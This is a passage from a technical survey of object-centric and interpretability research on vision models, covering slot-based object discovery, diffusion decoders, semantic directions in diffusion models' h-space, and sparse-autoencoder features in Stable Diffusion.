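Two further experiments show that the target matters more than the encoder. When the researchers gave Slot Attention a pretrained DINO encoder but kept the pixel target, the masks were striped. When they trained an encoder from scratch with DINO's features as the target, it scored an FG-ARI of 40.9 on COCO, close to the 40.5 with a frozen DINO encoder. Slots therefore seem to separate objects in photographs because of semantic supervision. In COMiT, extra supervision of the tokens hardly changed the attention maps, perhaps because the model does much less to make its 256 tokens cover different parts of the picture.

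K-means clustering of DINO features gets an mBO almost as high as DINOSAUR's, so the features already separate many of the objects. The slots mainly improve FG-ARI, which means they keep the parts of each object together better than k-means does.

DINOSAUR's slots can separate individual objects of the same kind, at least in rendered scenes. The model had an FG-ARI of 68.1 on a version of MOVi-C where each picture contained several copies of one object, compared with 68.6 on the normal pictures. A model that grouped by category would have merged the copies and scored lower.

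On photographs, the outcome depends on the decoder. DINOSAUR's simpler decoder computes each slot's contribution separately. Its other decoder, a transformer, predicts the features patch by patch, using all slots and the features of earlier patches. Seitzer and colleagues scored both decoders on COCO, once with a separate mask for each object and once with all objects of a class merged into one mask.

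| Decoder, COCO | FG-ARI | mBO, single objects | mBO, classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each slot | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| Transformer | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

The transformer's masks overlap better with both objects and classes, but its advantage is more than twice as large for classes. Its slots tend to cover several related objects at once, such as all the animals of one kind. Such a slot is bound to a category within one picture, but it isn't dedicated to that category, because another slot may cover that category in the next picture.

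A powerful decoder can also make most slots unnecessary. When the transformer decoder had to predict a finer grid of 784 features, the model used only one or two slots for the whole picture, and its FG-ARI fell to 13.1. Reducing the grid to 196 features restored the score to 35.8. The researchers attribute the low slot use to the decoder's capacity, which let it predict most features with little information from the slots.

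The results also vary between training runs, most of all near such a collapse. With an intermediate grid of 441 features, the FG-ARI averaged 20.1 over three runs with a standard deviation of 9.8, while the standard model varied by only about 1 point. Even when the score is stable, the slots can hold different things. Locatello and colleagues trained five models on CLEVR6 with 11 slots each. One model put the background in its own slot, but the models typically spread it over all the slots. FG-ARI would not show this difference because it ignores the background.

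### The number of slots

Models normally use the same number of slots for every picture in a dataset. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) still uses 7 slots for COCO, whose photographs contain at least two objects and often dozens, and 6 for Pascal VOC, a smaller collection in which many photographs show one large object.

A model with too few slots has to put several objects in one, and a model with too many splits single objects into parts. Seitzer and colleagues measured the effect on MOVi-E, whose scenes contain 11 to 23 objects. With 24 slots, enough for every scene, DINOSAUR had an FG-ARI of 65.1 and an mBO of 35.5. With 11 slots, its FG-ARI rose to 79.3 while its mBO fell to 32.7. The scores moved in opposite directions because FG-ARI is calculated over pixels, so splitting a large object lowers it a lot, while mBO weights every object equally, so it is higher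 when a model has enough slots for the small ones.

Differences in size cause a similar problem in street scenes. On KITTI, a collection of videos filmed from a car, DINOSAUR had an FG-ARI of 70.3 but an mBO of only 19.4. Its slots captured the large cars in front but merged small, distant objects with the houses around them.

On COCO, 7 slots worked best for finding classes and 9 to 11 for finding individual objects. No fixed number suits both a portrait and a crowded street. Someone has to choose the number, though users can change it after training, and Seitzer and colleagues found that DINOSAUR still works fairly well when they do.

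*When Slots Compete* (2026) proposes starting with too many slots and merging those whose attention maps overlap. This can repair an object that two slots share, but not one that they have split neatly into left and right halves. Starting with many slots also takes more computation in the original design. *Relational Abstractions for Spatial Reasoning with Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces this computation with a decoder that needs less memory during training. Neither approach determines the right level of detail, and often there isn't one. For example, a rider on a bicycle could be one object, two, or a dozen parts.

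### Diffusion models as decoders

DINOSAUR reconstructs features and cannot produce pictures. Jiang and colleagues gave slots a generative decoder in a model called Latent Slot Diffusion. It works like Stable Diffusion, but the slots take the place of the text prompt:

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, S)‖²

Here zₜ is the noisy grid code and S is the set of slots. The same loss trains both the U-Net and the Slot Attention encoder. The model does not need captions, because the slots describe the picture. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) developed a similar model in *SlotDiffusion*.

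In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the new model's advantage over transformer decoders grew as scenes became more complex, but the model overfitted on the very simple CLEVR scenes. Another version, Stable-LSD, used a pretrained Stable Diffusion model as its decoder. Stable Diffusion is a much better image generator, but it learned to follow text rather than slots. *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Object-Centric Learning and Compositional Generation* (Akan and Yemez, 2025) dealt with this mismatch by adding separate attention layers for the slots.

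Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026) found in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* that Stable-LSD could reconstruct a scene from all its slots but failed to draw recognisable content when the decoder received only one. A slot's mask may outline a dog while the information needed to draw the dog is spread over several slots, so the mask alone is weak evidence that the slot contains the object.

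Nguyen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the U-Net's attention weights, which must add up to 1 across the slots at each location, even if no slot is relevant there. Their model, CODA, adds 77 "register" vectors that are the same for every picture and can absorb the surplus attention. A second loss term penalises the encoder if the slots of the wrong picture also help the decoder remove noise. With these changes, single slots produce recognisable objects in the published examples. The researchers also report that CODA scores 6.14 points higher in FG-ARI on COCO than earlier models of this kind.

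### Where object discovery now stands

*Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) provides the broadest recent comparison. The paper's own model runs diffusion on the features of DINOv3, a newer relative of DINO, with the diffusion part trained from scratch. A separate, frozen decoder turns the finished features into pixels. The table gives the paper's figures for single-object mBO and for reconstruction FID, where lower is better.

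| Model | Uses Stable Diffusion | mBO, Pascal VOC | mBO, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | No | 24.6 | 17.2 | – |
| DINOSAUR (transformer, DINOv2) | No | 43.2 | 33.3 | – |
| SlotDiffusion | No | 50.4 | 31.0 | – |
| Slot-RAE (DINOv3) | No | 50.1 | 32.3 | 10.1 |
| Stable-LSD | Yes | 32.1 | 25.9 | 125.8 |
| CODA | Yes | 55.4 | 36.6 | 14.0 |
| GLASS | Yes | 58.9 | 40.6 | 21.5 |

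GLASS, a 2025 model, produces the best object masks in this comparison, but it uses automatically generated captions to guide its slots. CODA produces the best masks among the models without captions. Both benefit from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images paired with text, so their slots did not arise from images alone.

Among models that don't use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion decoder does not clearly improve object discovery on COCO. DINOSAUR with DINOv2 features scores slightly higher than Slot-RAE. Slot-RAE's lead over SlotDiffusion also depends on its newer features, because with DINOv2 features, Slot-RAE scores only 29.1. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that a slot model without a diffusion decoder outperformed all its baselines, including SlotDiffusion.

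GLASS's mBO of 40.6 on COCO is more than twice the original Slot Attention's score, but GLASS is still far from producing one accurate mask per object. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because seven slots can't each hold a single object when an image contains dozens. Slots seem to do much better when a picture has one or two prominent subjects, since scores are higher on Pascal VOC.

Image quality has improved more clearly, at least as measured by FID. Slot-RAE's reconstructions have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a fifth of the full brightness range. The same kind of autoencoder without slots reaches only 14.1 decibels, from which Chapin and colleagues conclude that the slots lose very little information. Their other measures don't support that conclusion. For example, on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference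 where lower is better, Slot-RAE scores 0.46 and the version without slots scores 0.25.

Chapin and colleagues also removed slots and exchanged them between unrelated photographs. If each slot held one complete object, the decoder should assemble a convincing new scene. Slot-RAE had the best results of the three models compared, yet its FID rose from 10.1 for reconstructions to 50.0 for the new combinations. Some increase is expected even if the model draws each object well, because a surfboard in a kitchen is unlike anything in COCO. But the decoder may also depend on slots that fit together, as it did in Stable-LSD, and FID cannot separate the two causes. Exchanging slots only between similar scenes, such as two kitchens, would more fairly test whether each slot holds a complete object.

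## Do diffusion models have a latent space organised by meaning?

Most diffusion models have no slots, so researchers have looked for meaning in how their internal vectors are arranged. For example, they have tested whether the same change to a vector has the same effect on every picture. The clearest positive result comes from a model designed with a separate code for meaning.

### The diffusion autoencoder

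*Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) adds an encoder to a diffusion model. The encoder turns a picture x₀ into a single vector z of 512 numbers, which the diffusion model's U-Net receives at every denoising step. Both networks train on the usual noise-prediction loss.

The noisy picture xₜ already shows part of x₀, so z lowers the loss only if it adds information that the noise hides. z has no spatial layout and enters the U-Net by scaling whole channels. It therefore affects every part of the picture at once, which makes it better suited to encoding lighting than the position of a small object.

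The 512 numbers in z cannot record every hair, so a second code, x_T, holds the remaining detail. To compute x_T, the trained model runs the denoising process backwards, from the picture to noise, with z fixed. This code has as many numbers as the picture, which is 49,152 for a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Denoising x_T with the same z returns the original almost exactly.

Preechakul and colleagues kept a portrait's z and drew new noise to find out what each code controls. The person stayed the same, while details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed. A new z produced a different person with a different face shape and lighting. On 30,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, reconstructions from z and random noise had an LPIPS of 0.073, compared with 0.011 when the model also used the encoded noise. How the information is divided between z and the noise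 depends on the size of z. In versions with less training, cutting z from 512 numbers to 64 raised the LPIPS with random noise from 0.092 to 0.162.

The space of z also allows smooth blending. Moving in a straight line from one portrait's z to another's, while blending their noise codes (x_T), gradually changed the pose, background and facial features. An ordinary diffusion model has only the noise code, and blending two noise codes gave pictures that kept the composition and background colours but resembled neither person. Preechakul and colleagues attribute this to x_T still depending heavily on the original pixel values. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (*There and Back Again*, 2024) likewise found that noise obtained by running the generation process backwards is less varied where the picture is smooth.

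Preechakul and colleagues trained a linear classifier on z for each of 40 labelled attributes, such as smiling, and used the classifier's weights as the direction for that attribute. Moving z in the smiling direction changed the mouth and left most of the picture unchanged. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.925, which means that, on average, a face with the attribute scored higher than a face without it in about 92.5% of pairs.

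StyleGAN2's vector code reached 0.891. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns one vector into a picture in a single pass. It has no encoder, so the researchers had to search for a code that roughly reproduced each photograph. Errors in that search may explain part of the gap.

The autoencoder was trained on a different collection of portraits, so its directions also worked on new photographs, but both collections contain only faces. Pictures unlike the training data still reconstruct well because x_T can store their pixel information, though Preechakul and colleagues warn that the codes for such pictures may no longer be meaningful.

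### h-space and the asymmetric step

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for a similar space in diffusion models that had no such encoder, without retraining them. They wanted to add a shift during generation that would, for example, make a face smile. Adding the shift to the network's output, the predicted noise ε̂, is simplest but has almost no effect.

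The reason lies in how a denoising step works. With xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε as before, a deterministic step is

P = (xₜ − σₜε̂) / αₜ

xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁P + σₜ₋₁ε̂

P is the model's current guess at the finished picture. The step mixes this guess with slightly less noise than before. Since ε̂ appears in both terms with opposite signs, adding Δ to it changes the result by

(−αₜ₋₁σₜ/αₜ + σₜ₋₁) · Δ

Suppose picture and noise have equal shares, so that αₜ = σₜ = 0.707, and the next step has αₜ₋₁ = 0.711 and σₜ₋₁ = 0.704. The first term then changes by −0.711Δ and the second by +0.704Δ, which leaves only −0.007Δ. The asymmetric step avoids this cancellation by using the shifted prediction in P and the original one in the noise term, so the full −0.711Δ remains, about a hundred times as much.

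Kwon and colleagues show examples in which a symmetric shift leaves the picture almost unchanged, but their proof covers only one step. A hundred remainders of 0.007Δ could add up to 0.7Δ if later steps did not correct them. The remainders are also larger when a model generates a picture in 40 big steps instead of 1,000 small ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues found that editing also works with the shift in both terms, so the asymmetric step strengthens edits but isn't essential.

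Even with the asymmetric step, a shift to ε̂ that worked for one face distorted others. Kwon and colleagues therefore applied the shift in h-space, the activations hₜ at the U-Net's narrowest layer, and the later layers turned it into a change in ε̂. They edited faces at 256 by 256 pixels, and in their diagram of a U-Net for that size, the narrowest layer is an 8-by-8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. That makes 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the 196,608 in the picture. But the layer has new values at every step, and 1,000 steps produce about 33 million numbers, so h-space is not a compact summary of a picture, unlike the diffusion autoencoder's z.

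The shift Δhₜ comes from a search guided by CLIP, which places pictures and texts in a common space:

1. The method takes the CLIP vectors for "face" and "smiling face" and notes the direction from the first to the second.
2. It adjusts Δhₜ until the change from the original to the edited picture points in the same direction, with a penalty for changing the picture too much.
3. A small network learns to compute Δhₜ from hₜ and t, so that new pictures need no new search. Training on 1,000 pictures took about 20 minutes.
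4. The shift applies only in the early steps, where the main content forms. For a smile, these run from step 1,000 down to step 513.

Kwon and colleagues also tried editing the other layers, but the narrowest worked best. Editing the first six had hardly any visible effect, editing the two next to the narrowest worked but was hard to tune, and editing later layers left severe artefacts.

### The four claimed properties

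Kwon and colleagues claim four properties for h-space that ε̂ lacks.

| Property | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | The same shift has the same effect on different pictures | A shift that made one face smile also worked on others, and the average shift over 20 pictures worked almost as well as individual ones |
| Linearity | A larger shift has a larger effect, and shifts can be added | Negative amounts, which training never used, gave gradual changes, and "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" could be combined |
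| Robustness | Random shifts leave the picture realistic | Random shifts as large as the smile shift changed little, and shifts three times as large gave varied but realistic pictures |
| Consistency across timesteps | One shift works at every editing step | A shift averaged over the editing steps gave similar results, with slight differences in details such as hair |

The evidence for these properties is mainly example pictures. Eighty people also compared 40 sets of h-space edits with edits made by DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model. They preferred the h-space edits in 94.9% of cases for ordinary face attributes and in 63.1% for larger changes, such as turning a person into a Pixar character. The comparison measured the quality of the edits but didn't test homogeneity, because the small network can compute a different shift for each picture.

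Homogeneity may also be easier to achieve with CelebA-HQ portraits because they are aligned. The mouth nearly always falls in the same cells of the 8-by-8 grid, so a fixed shift to those cells could produce a smile. The average shift also worked on photographs of churches, which are less uniform, but edits such as "Gothic" alter the whole building. Moving a face by 32 pixels, or one cell, and applying the same shift would test how much the smile direction depends on position.

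The claims about robustness and timesteps also have limits. Haas and colleagues found that larger random shifts in a face model quickly degraded the picture. Kwon and colleagues report that the shift for each step moves further from the average as generation proceeds, and suspect that consistency decreases towards the end.

### Directions found without labels

Haas and colleagues looked for the directions in which h-space varies most, rather than for directions that match a text description. They used a diffusion model trained on CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity faces. They generated many faces, stored hₜ at every step, and applied principal component analysis to each step separately. Each editing direction combined the components of the same rank from all steps. Some of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile, while random directions of the same length had little effect.

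These components mostly capture changes to the whole face, which vary most in the sample. To find smaller changes, Haas and colleagues took a single picture and computed the Jacobian ∂ε̂/∂hₜ, which describes how the predicted noise responds to small changes in hₜ. Its leading singular vectors are the directions that alter the prediction most, and the calculation can be limited to an image region such as the eyes. The method found directions that open the eyes or raise the eyebrows, and these had similar effects on other faces.

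Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used Riemannian geometry, in which the measure of distance can vary from point to point. They edited the noisy picture xₜ itself but measured changes by their effect on h-space, an approach that *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes. If J = ∂hₜ/∂xₜ, a small change v to the picture has the length

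‖v‖ₕ = √(vᵀJᵀJv)

If two changes are equally large in pixels, but one moves hₜ by 3 units and the other by 0.1, the first counts as 30 times as long. The longest directions by this measure are used for editing, and they differ between pictures because J does. The method is still in use, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) combines local Riemannian moves with the asymmetric step. However, it assumes that distances in h-space are meaningful, so its success is not fully independent evidence that they are.

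None of these methods labels the directions it finds, so someone has to look at the edited pictures and decide that a direction means "age". This makes large-scale analysis difficult, as *SCALEX* (2025) points out. The directions also depend on the sample, so a model that generates only faces will yield directions for faces. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) tries to avoid this dependence by deriving directions from the network's attention weights, without generating any pictures.

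### Why a direction is not a region for a category

A linear classifier for smiles divides the latent space in two, and the smiling side contains faces of every age and hair colour. A classifier for age divides the same space again, as does one for each of the 40 attributes that Preechakul and colleagues tested. Every portrait lies on one side or the other of each boundary, so no side is reserved for a single attribute.

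The word "region" can be misleading here. *ColorwAI* (2024), a study of recolouring textile designs with GANs and diffusion models, describes a method that uses such boundaries to divide the latent space into distinct regions, but these regions are halves of the space. It is a much stronger claim that a latent region is reserved for dogs, because that region would have to contain the codes of most dog pictures and few others.

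A boundary is also easy to find in a space with many dimensions. With d numbers per picture, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 pictures into any two groups, unless their codes all lie on one hyperplane. Each step of the U-Net described above has 32,768 numbers, so a classifier could perfectly separate 1,000 faces even if their labels were assigned at random. A boundary is evidence of organisation only if it also separates pictures that weren't used to find it.

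Kwon and colleagues also found shifts that produce things missing from the training pictures, turning faces into Neanderthals and churches into factories and department stores. Training on those faces cannot have reserved a region for Neanderthals, yet the search found a change to hₜ from which the later layers could draw one. Finding a direction therefore shows that the network can make a certain change from certain starting points, but not that training set aside a region for the result.

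A direction may also change more than the attribute it is named for. *CASL* (2026) notes that a stronger edit in h-space often alters the person's identity, the background or the lighting as well. One possible cause is that attributes occur together in the training pictures, as dogs and dusk did in the toy set. Haas and colleagues give a method for separating such directions by linear projection, but someone has to notice an overlap before the method can be used to remove it.

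### What h-space leaves out

Haas and colleagues tested how much of a picture the U-Net's narrowest layer determines, given that skip connections bypass it. They generated two faces and swapped the layer's activations hₜ at every step, while keeping each face's original noise. Features such as gender moved to the other picture, but the backgrounds did not. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) uses the same layer to transfer the content of one picture into another. The layer appears to hold much of the information about the main subject, but it doesn't determine the whole picture.

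On this basis, Schaerf distinguishes two kinds of synthesis. In "synthesis in a strict sense", a compact latent space wholly determines the picture, as in a GAN. In "synthesis in a broad sense", many layers contribute to the picture, as in a diffusion model. A GAN's latent space can be studied as the code of a picture, whereas a point in h-space is only one part of the process.

*Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) reports another limit, which is that vectors taken directly from h-space are noisy and inconsistent between steps. This is compatible with the consistent shifts that Kwon and colleagues report. If hₜ is the sum of one part that depends on the step and another that encodes a smile, the same shift can add a smile at every step, even though a picture's activations move far across the space during generation.

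### Tests on varied pictures

Most of the early evidence comes from models of faces, which don't have to separate faces from dogs or buildings. Kwon and colleagues could still edit pictures with a model trained on ImageNet, but they observed that its latent space was "not partitioned by classes". A single orange, a group of oranges, a cut orange and an orange segment had different latents. To find a direction, they had to collect pictures that looked alike. This observation appears in an appendix without measurements, but it is direct evidence against each category having its own region.

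Zeng and colleagues report the most direct evidence for clusters. They used captions from Food500-CAP, a collection of 24,700 food photographs with descriptions:

1. They gave each caption to a diffusion model as a prompt, always with the same random seed.
2. They recorded h-space at the first step only, using a version of the model that predicts the finished picture almost at once.
3. They projected the vectors onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together, and let a clustering algorithm form groups.

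Some groups were food categories, such as pies, salads, sandwiches and stir-fried noodles. Others shared an attribute, such as square dishes, takeout boxes or purple vegetables, so a salad in a square dish could belong to two groups. Zeng and colleagues report no score for how well the clusters match any set of categories, and t-SNE can make groups look more distinct than they are.

The clusters may also originate in the text. Captions about pie have similar text embeddings, which enter the U-Net through cross-attention. The clusters show that pie and soup differ in h-space, but the text encoder may already have separated them. Clustering the text embeddings alone would show how much the U-Net adds. Every caption also used the same seed, which removed variation that might have blurred the clusters.

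The averages of some clusters work as directions. When Zeng and colleagues added one of these averages to the activations for "a photo of food", the model drew bread, a square plate or a pot, depending on the cluster. Adding the averages for both square dishes and pots gave a square pot. This is a simple case of concept algebra, in which researchers add or subtract concept vectors. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, cluster averages don't need separate training for each concept. But the published result is one combination with one seed, and "square" and "pot" are easy to combine because one is a shape and the other an object. Adding two dishes, such as pie and soup, would be a harder test.

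Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that distances in h-space can predict the gender of the people pictured when the prompt doesn't specify it. They compared descriptions of people in ten professions with and without words for gender. For pilots, adding female words moved the vector further from the neutral one than adding male words did, and CLIP classified only 1.67% of the pictures from neutral prompts as showing women. For teachers, the two distances were almost equal, and the figure was 58.33%. The correlation over all ten professions works out at about −0.86. But the text embedding may already associate pilots with men, so this result doesn't show where the association arises.

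In *Diffusion Mental Averages*, Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026) used a variant of Stable Diffusion to try to draw an average picture of each of 12 concepts, including animals, people, objects and abstract ideas. Replacing hₜ with its average over many samples gave inconsistent pictures, because the skip connections still carried information from each sample. They therefore adjusted 1,000 noisy codes during the first 10 of 20 denoising steps until the activations of each approached the average. This produced sharp pictures that varied little between sets of random starting noise.

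This suggests that averages in h-space are useful within a concept, but it is weak evidence that the concept has its own region, because the prompt "cat" was present throughout and the model would have drawn a cat anyway. The method also had trouble with concepts that cover distinct kinds of things, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues considered h-space too variable between steps and samples to separate such kinds reliably, so they sorted the pictures with CLIP instead. Even then, averaging within a CLIP group often gave a picture that did not represent the group well. The researchers suspect that samples close together in CLIP's space may be scattered in h-space.

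*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports a more favourable result for artistic style. Pictures in the styles of different artists formed well-separated clusters in h-space at steps 0, 10, 25 and 50. If the full process has 1,000 steps, as is common, all four steps have little noise, so the result doesn't apply to the early stages of generation. Style tends to affect the whole picture, so it may be easier to separate than the different kinds of object that one word can cover.

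Diffusion transformers have no h-space in the original sense. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues report that their averaging method also works with DiT, an early diffusion transformer, so it doesn't depend on the U-Net's hourglass shape. *ELROND* (2026) finds directions for SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net, and reports that its method extends to the transformer Flux Schnell. The method samples 10,000 pictures for each concept and adds a direction to the embedding of a word in the prompt. Because the shift applies to one word, it can change one subject in a picture with limited effect on the others. But these directions lie in the text embedding, and *SCALEX* points out that such directions mainly reflect what the language model has learned and reveal little about how the image network arranges its activations.

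## Which internal features of a diffusion model mark out objects, and when do they form?

A shift in h-space can make a face smile, but it doesn't show which of the model's activations correspond to the mouth. Since 2024, several research groups have instead split the activations at each image location into a few components and mapped where each component appears. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns from the activations of a trained diffusion model without changing the model.

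### How a sparse autoencoder produces maps

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 blocks in which the vectors for the picture attend to each other and to the prompt. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each of the four blocks with the most visible effect on the picture:

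1. They generated pictures from 1.5 million captions and recorded how much the block changed the vector at each location, x = output − input. The locations form a 16-by-16 grid, so each block supplied 384 million vectors of 1,280 numbers.
2. The SAE's encoder computes a score for each of 5,120 features, s = W(x − b) + b′, where W, b and b′ are learned.
3. A rule called TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The researchers tried values of k from 10 to 160.
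4. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's vector f and adds up the results, x̂ = b + Σ sᵢfᵢ.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error ‖x − x̂‖².

A feature that never reaches the top k gets no training signal and stays useless. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used the same kind of SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and give the full loss, which includes a remedy:

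loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) · ‖e − ê‖²

Here e = x − x̂ is the remaining error, and ê is an attempt to reconstruct it from features that have been inactive for a long time. The second term gives those features a training signal.

A picture with four locations shows why the limit on active features matters. Suppose each x has two numbers, and the SAE has learned three feature vectors: dog (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and fence (0.6, 0.8). The biases are zero, each score is the dot product of x and the feature vector, and k is 1.

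| Location | x | Dog score | Grass score | Fence score | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | fence: 5 |
| Top right | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3 | fence: 3 |
| Bottom left | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | dog: 3 |
| Bottom right | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | grass: 4 |

An SAE that could use two features per location might describe the top-left corner as 3 × dog + 4 × grass, with no error. A separate feature for the fence would reduce the error only if the SAE were limited to one feature per location. This limit also lets the SAE learn more features than there are numbers in x, because few of them are active at once.

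All locations share the same encoder, so each feature has a map of scores across the picture. In the example, the fence feature's map is 5 and 3 along the top and 0 below. Each x belongs to a fixed place in the grid, but a feature is a direction that can be active at any place. A dog feature can therefore track a dog across the frame even if no latent vector does.

Tinaz and colleagues looked at the ten most active features in several pictures and found three kinds. Most features covered one kind of content, such as pavement, people or food. Others were active almost everywhere, and may encode style or setting. A few were active only in one corner or along one edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that this last kind is an artefact of training, which encourages the SAE to use k features even where fewer than k are meaningful. Several features often covered the same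 bowl of food, so more than one feature may mark out the same object.

The maps also leave out a large part of the activations. With k = 20, the features of Tinaz and colleagues explain between 45% and 65% of the variance in the activations that the prompt influences, depending on the block and the denoising step. A neat map doesn't by itself show that the diffusion model learned the feature, so a comparison with an SAE trained on a random network is useful.

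### Composition, detail and style in SDXL Turbo

Because a feature is a direction, researchers can add it to the activations during generation and see what changes. Surkov and colleagues let users paint a mask over part of the picture, and then computed

x′ = x + a · f

at the locations inside the mask, where a sets the strength. In one example, they added a "tiger texture" feature to a cat's whole body except its ears. They changed x directly instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, so the variance that the SAE misses stayed in place.

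To find out what each block does, the researchers removed the blocks one at a time and examined the most active features for a prompt requesting a film still of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue.

| Block, in order of processing | Apparent role | Features for the sloth picture | Effect of strengthening or weakening them |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | The sloth, the tuxedo, party decorations | Whole elements change or disappear, such as a string of lights |
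| mid.0 | Unclear | Lower right of a face, left border of the main object | Very slight |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | Suit buttons, collars, lower jaws of animals | Local changes, though some features don't have the expected effect |
| up.0.1 | Style | Light, shadow, animal hair | Local changes in colour, lighting and texture |

The features in down.2.1 come closest to one feature per object. When Surkov and colleagues used an empty prompt and turned off all the other features in that block, a single feature often produced the element it stood for. Under the same test, features from up.0.1 produced textures, and those from up.0.0 produced abstract pictures that were hard to relate to details such as buttons or collars. Features for such details evidently need the rest of the picture, since they may add buttons to a suit but can't draw the suit itself.

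Some features in mid.0 don't fit any of the four kinds of specialisation. One marks the lower right of a face wherever the face appears in the image, so it encodes a position within an object. This block's weak effects are also surprising, because face edits in earlier diffusion models worked best at the middle of the U-Net. One possible reason is that all four blocks here use the same 16-by-16 grid, so the middle is not a bottleneck as it was in those models.

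The SAEs were trained on one-step generation, but their features also worked in the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and in the standard SDXL model, which takes 20 steps or more. SDXL runs its network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two results. A feature added to both runs therefore largely cancels out. Surkov and colleagues got the best results by adding the feature to one run and subtracting it from the other.

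### Testing features with RIEBench

The table above rests on one prompt and on the researchers' reading of example pictures. For a broader test, they created RIEBench, which transfers features from one picture to another:

1. The model generates pictures from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute bunny and a cute pig, starting from the same noise.
2. A segmentation network outlines the bunny and the pig.
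3. The method averages each feature's activation inside each outline and divides it by the total for all features. It then ranks the features by the difference, γ = (share in the pig) − (share in the bunny).
4. The model generates the bunny again. During generation, the method adds the features with the highest γ where the pig would be and subtracts those with the lowest γ where the bunny is.
5. Two scores measure the result. CLIP similarity to the pig prompt shows whether the edit worked, and LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference, shows how far the picture has moved from the original.

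The test covers nine kinds of edit and 296 pairs of prompts, after the researchers removed pairs with faulty pictures or outlines. For the same amount of visual change, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than the model's individual neurons did in every category except deleting an object, where the object sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the frame. In the same eight categories, SAE features also did better than copying the block's whole update inside the outline, though that simple method worked well too.

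RIEBench supports the claim that the features affect the picture, but it provides weaker evidence about any single feature. Some settings transfer 160 features at once, and a group of features can make a pig appear in another picture even if none of them individually represents pigs. A more direct test for a dedicated feature would be to transfer one feature at a time and check whether it has the same effect in many pictures.

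The researchers also counted how many of the transferred features came from each block. Most came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for changes to objects and their poses, which agrees with the roles in the table. Few came from down.2.1, the supposed composition block, despite its strong effects in the examples. This may be because the two pictures share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so they often have the same composition, and a feature that is equally active in both has a γ of zero. The counts measure which activations differ between two pictures, so they are weak evidence about how much each block matters.

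### Coarse and fine categories in Stable Diffusion

Features that respond to a suit or a sloth could reflect the prompt, which names both. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) avoided this problem by giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 real photographs with an empty prompt, so any difference in activations between dog breeds had to come from the photographs. They added a little noise to each photograph, ran the U-Net once, and trained SAEs on the activations of different layers.

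They averaged the activations over the whole image before training, so their features don't show where in the image they respond. A "Persian cat" feature might respond to the cat or to the sofa such cats tend to lie on. The method can still show how finely each layer sorts images.

On a collection of pet photographs, features from the bottleneck grouped pictures by general arrangement, such as animals on a blanket or dogs seen from the side. Features from the second decoder block grouped them by breed, and those from the third by properties like a grass background. To measure how specific each feature was to a class, Kim and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten photographs that activated it most. A lower value suggests a more specific feature.

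| Layer | Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | Caltech-101 (varied objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 |
| First decoder block | 9.90 | 15.65 |
| Second decoder block | 8.59 | 21.33 |
| Third decoder block | 9.67 | 25.61 |

The second decoder block is the best layer for distinguishing breeds, and the bottleneck is best for broad categories. Kim and colleagues suggest that rough shape is enough to tell a ship from an elephant, but that telling breeds apart requires finer information from a later layer.

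This measure is crude because class numbers are arbitrary. A feature that responds equally to breeds 1 and 2 gets a value of 0.5, while one that responds equally to breeds 1 and 37 gets 18, even if the second pair looks more alike. Ten random pictures from the collection's 37 breeds would give a value of about 10, so 8.59 is only a modest improvement on chance. Some of the features in that average could still be very pure.

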